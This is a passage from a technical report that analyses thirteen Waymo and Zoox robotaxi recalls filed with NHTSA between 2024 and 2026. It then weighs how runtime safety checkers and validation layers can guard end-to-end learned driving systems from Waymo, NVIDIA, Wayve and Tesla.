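The manufacturer writes the recall filing, called a Part 573 report after the federal rule that requires it. The report gives the number of vehicles, the defect, the danger it creates, a chronology and the remedy. According to NHTSA's letter to Zoox, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), a company that has reported a defect may not put an affected vehicle on the market until it has applied the remedy, and it must send the agency eight quarterly progress reports.

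The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left empty in all six of its filings up to June 2026, though it explained some causes elsewhere on the form. The form has no field for what the vehicle's other safety layers did, so readers may learn that a car hit a gate but not whether a second system tried to brake.

NHTSA often plays a part in recalls that companies call voluntary. Zoox told NHTSA its preliminary view that its cars' needless hard braking was not a defect, then filed a recall "in light of NHTSA's position". Waymo filed its February 2024 recall after its own analysis and "consultations with NHTSA", according to a statement published by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

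### Thirteen recalls in under three years

The table covers recalls by Waymo and Zoox from February 2024 to November 2026. Details of the two November 2026 recalls come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Details of the other recalls come from the NHTSA filings.

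| Filed | Company | Vehicles | Error | Reported harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Mispredicted the motion of a towed pickup | Two minor collisions | Software |
| Jun 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Hit a utility pole while pulling over | One collision | Software and map |
| Mar 2025 | Zoox | 258 | Braked hard without need | Two crashes that injured motorcyclists | Software |
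| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Wrongly expected a car to pull out | One collision | Software |
| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | 16 collisions, no injuries | Software |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Could lose track of a person lying beside the car | No contact | Software |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 12 citations, no collisions | Software |
| Dec 2025 | Zoox | 332 | Crossed lane lines near intersections | 62 crossings, no collisions | Software, in two steps |
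| May 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | One car drove into a flooded lane | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Jun 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway work zones | 13 entries | Software and operating changes |
| Jul 2026 | Zoox | 105 | Drove into heavy smoke at a fire | No injuries | Software |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 entries, no collisions | Freeway driving suspended |
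| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Mishandled police hand signals | One collision | Software |

The Next Web counted four Zoox recalls in roughly 13 months, while the filings show five in the 16 months to July 2026. One report listed by The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, said the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles, probably repeating the June figure.

The number of vehicles in a recall shows how many cars ran the faulty software, not how dangerous the fault was. Waymo's eight recalls add up to about 22,000 vehicles because the company recalled many cars several times.

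### Obstacles that the cars hit or lost

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software had probably mispredicted where the pickup would go. Both cars ran the same software, so the second was likely to repeat the first's mistake.

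The pickup was a large object in plain view. A simple checker that projected the pickup's measured velocity forward, as the one in *Mosaic* does, would probably have predicted that it would stay in the Waymo's lane. A checker that reused the planner's prediction would have repeated the prediction error.

The utility pole is a more awkward case, because the car hit it during the kind of maneuver that fallback relies on. In May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it struck a wooden pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a crash:

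1. The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. Perception had given the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. Software needs some such estimate so that a car doesn't brake hard for a plastic bag. The car had therefore detected the pole but underestimated the damage from hitting it. A checker that treated every solid object alike would have stopped the car, but it would also have caused more false braking.

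Waymo's cars also hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes these collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, but does not give the number of each. NHTSA knew of seven when it questioned Waymo in May 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more.

A chain is hard for a geometric checker to detect, too. If a lidar's scan lines are 0.1 degrees apart, they are 3.5 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a taut chain one centimetre thick can fall between two of them. A gate should be much easier to detect. The recall filing does not indicate whether Waymo's independent collision-avoidance systems were running or why they didn't prevent the collisions.

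Zoox's obstacle cases involved prediction and tracking. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas was travelling at over 40 mph when a car edged out of a driveway and stopped. The software made what NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) calls an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and couldn't avoid a collision when the car stayed put. The car in the earlier braking example needed 29 metres to stop from 72 km/h (45 mph), so a last-moment checker could have intervened too late even if it had located the other car correctly.

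A month later in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the software could stop detecting a person lying right next to a stopped or very slow vehicle. The defect resembles the one behind Cruise's recall 23E-086, filed 18 months earlier.

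Zoox argued that faster vehicles did not pose this risk, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. But an alert is useful only if the vehicle stays still until someone responds. Zoox does not say in the filing whether the system registered the scooter's impact, or whether an alert would have kept the robotaxi still.

### School buses and closed lanes

Some of the later recalls involved software that misjudged what a sign, signal or line of cones required, so the car took a clear path that it should not have taken. A collision checker can't detect such an error because there may be nothing to collide with.

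US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars did stop or begin to stop, but some then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually clear account of the cause:

1. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
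3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could conclude that it was in the bus's way.
4. The car then drove on to stop obstructing the bus.

The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so a change in one part of the software had made another part dangerous. Terrosi and colleagues found a similar problem in simulation, where retraining a driving model made an unchanged monitor less useful.

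Waymo noted that its systems for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional" while its cars passed the buses. Those systems reduce the danger but don't remove it. Suppose a car passes a bus at 30 km/h and a child steps out from in front of the bus, 5 metres ahead of the car. If the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it hits the child at about 20 km/h. The law requires drivers to stop so that the child's safety doesn't depend on emergency braking.

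A different kind of checker, one with a fixed rule against moving while the stop arm was out, could have overridden the decision to drive on, because the cars had recognised the buses and were yielding to them. Aurora's invariants are rules of this type.

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operating changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. SFist (2026) quoted a passenger from that week who said the car "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from police.

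Rows of cones block a lane mostly by convention, since a car can easily drive between them. Federal guidance allows cones to stand up to 110 feet (34 metres) apart along a closed lane on a 55 mph road. If no workers or vehicles are directly ahead, a corridor check finds a clear path.

Collision avoidance may have made the problem worse. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the work zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that swerves away from a vehicle ahead may treat an empty closed lane as the safest place to go.

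Waymo's June remedy improved the car's recognition of work zones and made it slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help. In effect, the company tried to make the car respond to a misjudgement that would otherwise go unnoticed. That response still required the perception system to recognise the work zone, even if only after the car had entered it.

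Zoox's December 2025 recall covered a more varied set of errors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) reports 62 cases of Zoox vehicles crossing lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. The causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles, sudden changes of route, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Some vehicles then stopped in front of an oncoming lane. Braking is a poor default there because the danger comes from vehicles approaching the stationary robotaxi.

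### Floodwater and smoke

Two recalls involve situations closer to an ODD exit. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio during extreme weather. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

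This car had a usable trigger but responded too weakly. As an immediate remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. That is a sensible way to reduce the risk quickly, but it relies on predicting where water will collect, so a burst water main on a dry day could still put a car in the same situation. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told it to submit a description of that remedy.

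In the Zoox case, the trigger itself seems to have failed. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas approached a fire hidden by heavy smoke. Emergency crews had not yet put out cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from remote staff, and the crews placed cones across two of the three lanes.

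Some part of the software eventually reacted, but Zoox doesn't identify which. The corridor check in Wang and colleagues' patent should reject a path when the sensors can't detect the road over the car's full stopping distance. Thick smoke could prevent them from detecting it, so such a check might have slowed the vehicle before it reached the fire. But the check could have failed if the software filtered out the smoke as sensor noise, or if radar detected enough beyond the smoke for the path to seem clear.

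### November 2026

Waymo's remedies for school buses and work zones both came into question in the same month. On 6 November, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to investigate whether the school-bus remedy had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the new software.

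The remedy didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly nine months of school followed before the query opened. If incidents had continued at the same rate, about 80 percent would have come after the remedy. If only slightly more than half came after it, the rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. NHTSA will also have to allow for changes in the amount of driving and find out whether the later incidents had the same cause.

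The freeway remedy failed more clearly. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and reopened freeway rides to passengers in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo released another software update on 6 November to reduce the risk. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off lanes.

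These three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. It treated the police car as an obstacle to get around, but a human driver would normally understand that the police wanted everyone to stay behind.

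California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, until the company demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, and cited the restrictions and fixes that had followed the May incidents. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide the following week.

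On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. The first covers closed freeway lanes, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a final remedy. Until it has one, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways. This is an effective safeguard because a car only has to recognise which road it is on.

The second recall concerns how the cars respond to officers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. The software apparently did not retain the instruction long enough after losing sight of the officer, whereas a person would have remembered it. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

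### Whether a trigger existed

None of the thirteen recalls began with a detected fault. Grouping them by what a protective layer could have responded to gives this result:

| Possible trigger | Recalls | Known events |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in or beside the path | Towed pickup, utility pole, gates and chains, car in driveway, person beside the car | 20 collisions and one case without contact |
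| Dangerous conditions | Floodwater, smoke | Two entries |
| No obstacle needed for the error | School buses, lane crossings, work zones, closed lanes, police signals | At least 100 events, one of them a collision |
| No real danger | Needless hard braking | Two collisions |

Five of the thirteen recalls were mainly for errors of meaning, which a collision checker could have done little about. Another five involved something solid that the car hit or lost track of. The pole and the gates are the clearest cases where a collision checker should have helped, because its purpose is to stop the car for objects in its path.

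The grouping requires some judgement. The pole could count as an error of meaning, since the car detected it but misjudged its importance, and some lane crossings began with a mislabelled vehicle. Even counting the pole, errors of meaning would make up only six of thirteen.

The hypothesis fits the later recalls much better. The six recalls up to May 2025 were the five obstacle cases and the needless braking, while the seven since then were the five errors of meaning and the two cases of dangerous conditions. The companies may have become better at avoiding obstacles, while expansion to freeways and more cities exposed their cars to more closures, emergency scenes and buses. Seven recalls are too few to be sure, and regulators may have become more willing to act on errors that had not yet caused a crash.

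Event counts can't settle the matter either, because companies usually learn of an obstacle error when a car hits something but can learn of an error of meaning from a citation, a video or a complaint. A car that nearly hits a gate but stops in time may leave no public record.

Claims Journal (2025) reports that both crashes attributed to needless braking by Zoox vehicles injured motorcyclists. Making a checker more sensitive to poles and chains could therefore also cause harm, by causing more needless braking.

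### What recalls leave out

Recalls record the errors that the fallback layers did not stop, so they can't show how many crashes the layers prevented. Suppose a planner makes 1,000 dangerous errors, 950 involving obstacles and 50 involving meaning. A checker that catches 99 percent of the obstacle errors and no errors of meaning would miss about 10 obstacle errors and all 50 errors of meaning. Errors of meaning would then make up more than 80 percent of the errors on record, even though they were only 5 percent of the planner's dangerous errors.

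The shift since 2025 could therefore mean that collision checkers are working well, or equally that the main planners have improved and the checkers rarely need to intervene. Outsiders can't tell which without the companies' own intervention counts.

Wilkins quotes Waymo as calling the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". This is partly true, because a company that can update its whole fleet in days should file recalls readily, and one that hid its errors would file fewer. Waymo updated its software and maps within about two weeks of the pole collision. But speed matters less if the remedy doesn't work, and Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after operating changes in the spring and software updates in June and November.

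According to Rivers, Waymo also points to its crash record and now claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The recalls don't contradict that figure, since nearly all of the recent incidents ended without a collision, but the figure doesn't show that driving into a work zone is safe. Eleven work-zone entries without a collision show only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about one in four such entries would end in a collision.

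## Fallback when the planner is learned end to end

In several recall filings, Waymo and Zoox identified the stage of the software that had failed, such as the prediction of where a towed pickup would go. An end-to-end network may have no separate prediction stage. Without one, an error is harder to trace afterwards, and a checker has less to inspect before the car acts.

### What a checker loses

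Tesla describes one of the purest end-to-end designs. In a talk transcribed as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, says a single network takes in video from seven or eight cameras, the route and the car's motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. The network can also output objects, traffic lights and road edges. Elluswamy calls these outputs auxiliary, and engineers use them for debugging.

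An end-to-end network's auxiliary list of objects is less useful to a checker than the list in a modular stack. A modular planner works from its list, so a checker that reads the list has the same information as the planner. In an end-to-end network, the list and the steering are two outputs of the same internal calculation, and they can disagree. A checker can stop the car if the list includes a pedestrian whom the steering ignores, but not if both miss the pedestrian. Engineers could measure this limit by collecting simulated pedestrian crashes and counting how often the pedestrian appeared on the list in time to brake. If that happened in 70 crashes out of 100, a checker that relied on the list could prevent at most 70.

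The checker may also have no planned path to check. Many end-to-end planners still output a path several seconds long, but some output only the next command. At 72 km/h and ten commands a second, each command covers 2 metres, while the car in the earlier braking example needed 29 metres to stop. So the checker has to test whether the car could still brake safely after the command, as in the Simplex architecture, which requires knowing where other road users are.

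Other layers don't need readable outputs. A backup computer still takes over when the heartbeats stop, spare brakes still work, and an emergency stop needs little more than those brakes. A collision-avoidance system with its own perception, like Zoox's, can still look for obstacles if it receives the car's approximate path. Pulling over is harder to preserve, because either the network must be trained to do it, including with sensors missing, or the developer must keep a second planner for it.

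### Waymo's Foundation Model

Waymo trains its software end to end but keeps some readable outputs. According to Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, the company published its design on 9 December 2025 to show AI specialists how it differs from competitors' systems. Waymo calls the design its Foundation Model, and it works as follows:

1. A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and also embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning the network has learned for itself.
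2. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, it can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
3. A "World Decoder" uses both sets of outputs to predict what other road users will do, map the road and generate paths for the car.
4. A validation layer checks each path.

The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses large "teacher" versions to train smaller "student" models, a process called distillation. The onboard software has the same structure as the large model. The vision-language model is too slow for real-time control and has a poor sense of space, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, so the faster encoder handles immediate reactions.

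During training, corrections pass through the whole model, so correcting a driving error can improve perception as well as planning. The validation layer can check the objects and road elements, which remain readable. However, the decoder also receives the embeddings, so it can use information missing from the object list. Waymo's checker therefore has more information to check than one attached to Tesla's network, but perhaps less than one in a fully modular stack.

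### How independent the validation layer is

In December 2025, Waymo described the validation layer as separate from the model that generates paths. In August 2026, it called the layer independent and "AI-based". The layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and Waymo wrote that the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The company does not explain how the layer combines its learned parts with the fixed limits.

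Physical limits are easier to check than traffic laws. A car that takes a bend with a 50-metre radius at 54 km/h accelerates sideways at 4.5 m/s². A checker with a limit of 4 m/s² can reject that path from its shape and speed alone, even if perception has missed something. To check traffic laws, it has to know whether the light is red or the lane is closed.

That knowledge may come from the World Decoder, which generates the paths and, according to Waymo's December post, also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer depends on those signals, it shares the encoder's errors. Suppose the driver proposes 100 dangerous paths, 60 because of perception errors and 40 despite correct perception. A flawless checker that shares the driver's perception can stop only the 40. If it had its own perception and caught half of the other 60, it would stop 70.

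Neither post specifies whether the layer uses its own perception, computer or training data, so "independent" could mean anything from a separate program to a separate path between the sensors and the brakes.

The software that evaluates the driver raises a similar problem. Waymo built an AI "Critic" to look for bad driving on the road and in simulation, so that it wouldn't rely on the driver to evaluate itself. But Waymo adapts the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same Foundation Model. If that model fails to recognize a type of lane closure, the Critic might not flag a car for driving into one. Waymo also uses reports from riders and local communities, which are a more independent check.

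Making a checker partly learned can help it catch risks that a geometric test misses. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) compares a geometric collision test with an evaluator that combines rules and learning. One planner's paths never overlapped another road user within four seconds, so the geometric test registered no danger, but the evaluator's learned part detected a risky interaction. The two methods also ranked two of the planners in opposite orders. With at most 15 clips per planner, the comparison can't show how many crashes a learned checker would prevent.

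A learned checker might also detect semantic errors, such as passing a stopped school bus. Such errors account for much of the recent recall record. But nobody can prove a learned checker free of flaws, so Littlewood and Rushby's method of multiplying probabilities no longer applies.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in October and November 2026, after the company had described a layer that checks traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". This is discouraging, because the layer either approved those paths or did not cover that kind of error.

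### What NVIDIA, Wayve and Tesla use instead

| Developer | What normally drives | What can overrule it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Distilled Foundation Model | Validation layer | Physical limits and traffic laws, with inputs partly undisclosed |
| NVIDIA | End-to-end stack | An evaluator that can choose a conventional stack | Confidence, safety and comfort |
| Wayve | End-to-end network | A safety driver, in London | The driver's own view of the road |
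| Tesla | End-to-end network | No separate arbiter described | None described |

NVIDIA's driving system pairs an end-to-end stack, which runs its Alpamayo model, with a conventional perception and planning stack. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving, and the conventional stack adds limits and redundancy.

Accounts differ on how the car chooses between the two stacks. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler, conventional stack when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a car that compares the two stacks' paths and picks the safest and most comfortable one, which an NVIDIA executive said is usually the learned stack's. The system may do both.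 A switch based on confidence won't trigger when the network is wrong but its confidence is high. Comparing paths can catch such an error if the conventional stack has detected the hazard and the evaluator gives safety enough weight over comfort.

Quartz adds that the system runs ten quick predictions for every input and acts when eight agree on a safe move. This filters out random variation between predictions. But if one network makes all ten predictions from the same images, a pedestrian it misses will be absent from all of them.

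Both stacks in the CLA run on a single chip, so one hardware fault could stop them together. This is tolerable because the CLA is a Level 2 car, whose human driver supervises it and takes over when needed. Ali Kani, who heads NVIDIA's automotive team, told Quartz that Level 4 needs more computing power and redundant sensors, including lidar. NVIDIA plans to deploy robotaxis with partners in 2027. NVIDIA says its Halos software for such vehicles surrounds learned models with rule-based functions that have their own perception and emergency braking, and isolates critical functions so that failures don't reach the controls. If that perception also uses separate sensors, the design would be stronger than the CLA's.

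Wayve, a British company, trains one large model to drive from sensor data. It began carrying passengers in London with Uber on 3 September 2026, with supervision, according to Futurum Group's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads* (2026). OECD's *Uber and Wayve Launch Licensed Self-Driving Robotaxis in London* (2026) reports 15 licensed vehicles. The safety driver is the fallback for now, so the service does not yet show how Wayve would handle fallback without one.

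In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the design has to be safe in itself and support a "robust behavioral safety case", but he doesn't describe a runtime checker. Suppliers may provide one, since Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* reports that Wayve and Qualcomm offer the network together with active safety systems. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes Wayve's work with the university on testing whether driving datasets are good enough. These tests provide evidence about the network before it drives, but they can't stop the car from following a bad path on the road.

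Wayve has advertised for someone to build the safety-case architecture for its first robotaxi, so the full safety case may still be unfinished. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025) describes an impressive test ride through German traffic but lists how to structure safety cases for opaque models among the subjects still to discuss.

Tesla's case rests mainly on testing. Elluswamy describes replaying old failures with new versions of the network and having the network drive through realistic video generated by a second network. According to a profile published with the talk, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had no safety driver by early 2026. Tesla may have other safeguards on board, but Elluswamy does not mention any in the talk that could overrule the network.

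### The case for end-to-end driving, and Waymo's reply

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that rules can't capture good judgement. Elluswamy's example is a car that briefly enters an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. To write rules for this, programmers would have to assign numbers to how bad it is to drive through water and how bad it is to cross the line, for every speed and every view of the road. A network can learn the trade-off from human drivers.

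They also argue that information is lost between perception and planning, because a list of objects can't easily represent all of the network's uncertainty about them. Elluswamy showed a video in which a car ahead spun towards a barrier, and the Tesla braked at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back into the lane. A checker that assumed constant velocity would have predicted that the spinning car would leave the lane. Cruise's planner failed in a similar way in October 2023, when it did not account for one road user hitting another. But Tesla chose its video, and one success doesn't show how often the network predicts such events.

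Kendall objects to the checks themselves, arguing that combining rules with a learned driver can produce "the worst of both worlds" or simply add cost and complexity. For example, a rule against entering the oncoming lane could strand a car behind a puddle or a parked van, where it might be hit from behind. Kendall also considers it naive to expect every action of an intelligent machine to be traceable to a line of code.

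Waymo accepts part of this and has replaced many specialised networks with a few large ones. It now prefers to learn what matters from data rather than rely on "brittle human priors". But it rejects letting the network drive unchecked. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. He points out that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't undo a mistake by trying again.

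Waymo has driven far more without a human driver than its end-to-end rivals, so its experience deserves weight. But Waymo gives no test results for the systems it rejected, and Axios notes that the standards it recommends favour its own head start.

The two companies also disagree about learning from people. Elluswamy wrote that training on human data gives robots human values, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, warns in the slides *Foundation models For autonomous driving* that copying expert drivers can be an incomplete goal and lead to safety hazards. The slides show a simulated driver that came too close to a pedestrian until further training on human preferences taught it to yield. This example supports caution about imitation, though the remedy was more training rather than a separate check.

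### Crashes with and without a check

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests Kendall's objection more directly, in simulation. It adds a rule-based guard to an end-to-end network called TFv6 without retraining the network. The guard uses the network's detected objects, overhead map and planned path, and radar returns. Its five rules cover obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering. Each rule sets a limit on the throttle, brakes or steering, and the guard changes an unsafe command to the nearest one that meets every limit.

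For example, if a stop line is 20 m away and the guard assumes braking at 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is √(2 × 4 × 20), or 12.6 m/s (about 46 km/h). If the light is red and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the guard brakes.

The team used Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Each pair stages the same hazard with familiar objects on one route and unfamiliar objects on the other.

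| Result | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Familiar routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes driven too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

These results partly support both sides. The guard prevented many collisions, but it slightly reduced the number of clean runs on familiar routes. It also made the car slower overall, and more routes timed out. On a real street, some of those delays would block traffic or raise the risk of the car being hit from behind.

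The radar was particularly useful because it let the guard brake for solid objects that the cameras had not recognised, including a wall painted to look like open road. But when the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car, because it had no safer path to switch to. *Mosaic*'s second planner addresses that weakness.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The network and its settings were the same, but the overall scores without the guard came from a public leaderboard, while the team ran the guarded version itself. The network also drove very poorly without the guard. If no route had more than one kind of collision, it crashed on 26 percent of routes that averaged 219 metres, or about once every 0.8 kilometres.

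*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) isolates the effect of one check more clearly. Its system adjusts a learned planner's paths and tests whether the car's outline would overlap another vehicle's. On 36 simulated routes, the system had 10 collisions with the overlap test and 17 without it. The car drove almost exactly the same distance either way, so the test didn't reduce collisions by keeping the car still. The numbers are small, but they show that a simple geometric test can help a learned planner.

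*PC-Diffuser* (2026) reports a larger reduction, with a safety filter cutting a learned planner's collision rate from 100 percent to about 10 percent. The test set contained only scenarios in which the planner had crashed without the filter, so it could not show whether the filter causes crashes in other scenarios. Overall driving scores rose on two broader test sets, from 0.83 to 0.88 and from 0.69 to 0.78, which makes it less likely that the first test missed a serious drawback.

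Better training can achieve similar reductions without an onboard check. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that retraining two end-to-end planners on scenes designed to expose their weaknesses cut their collision rates in simulation from 28.0 to 12.2 percent and from 37.5 to 19.2 percent. This is good evidence for the supporters' view that developers should improve the planner first.

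A check may still help after retraining. The guard on TFv6 removed a little under half of the collisions. If it removed the same share for the first retrained planner, the collision rate would fall from 12.2 to about 6.6 percent. But retraining may already have removed the crashes that the guard is best at preventing, as Terrosi and colleagues found with a different driver and monitor. None of these four experiments tested a retrained planner with a guard.

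### What survives of a fallback argument

The argument about detected faults holds up best, because a broken sensor or a dead computer is just as detectable when a single network drives the car. But something else must be able to stop the car, using hardware that the fault has not disabled. Two stacks on one chip don't meet that condition. If the backup is also supposed to pull over, the developer has to test it with the main network switched off, since it can no longer use that network's perception of the road.

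The developer needs an explicit trigger for ODD exits. Kendall says that Wayve's cars have learned to slow down in London fog and drive according to what they can see. That is sensible, but slowing down does not establish whether the fog is too thick to continue. A separate visibility monitor could make that decision, and a fixed map boundary can still keep the car inside its service area.

Protection against undetected misjudgements depends on what the checker can determine independently of the network. It can always enforce limits on acceleration and steering, because this requires only the car's speed and the proposed command or path. It can prevent some collisions using the objects the network detects, as the guard on TFv6 did, but it needs separate perception to detect people the network has missed. To handle a closed lane or a police officer's signal, it would also need to interpret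 the scene independently, probably with a second learned model trained on different data.
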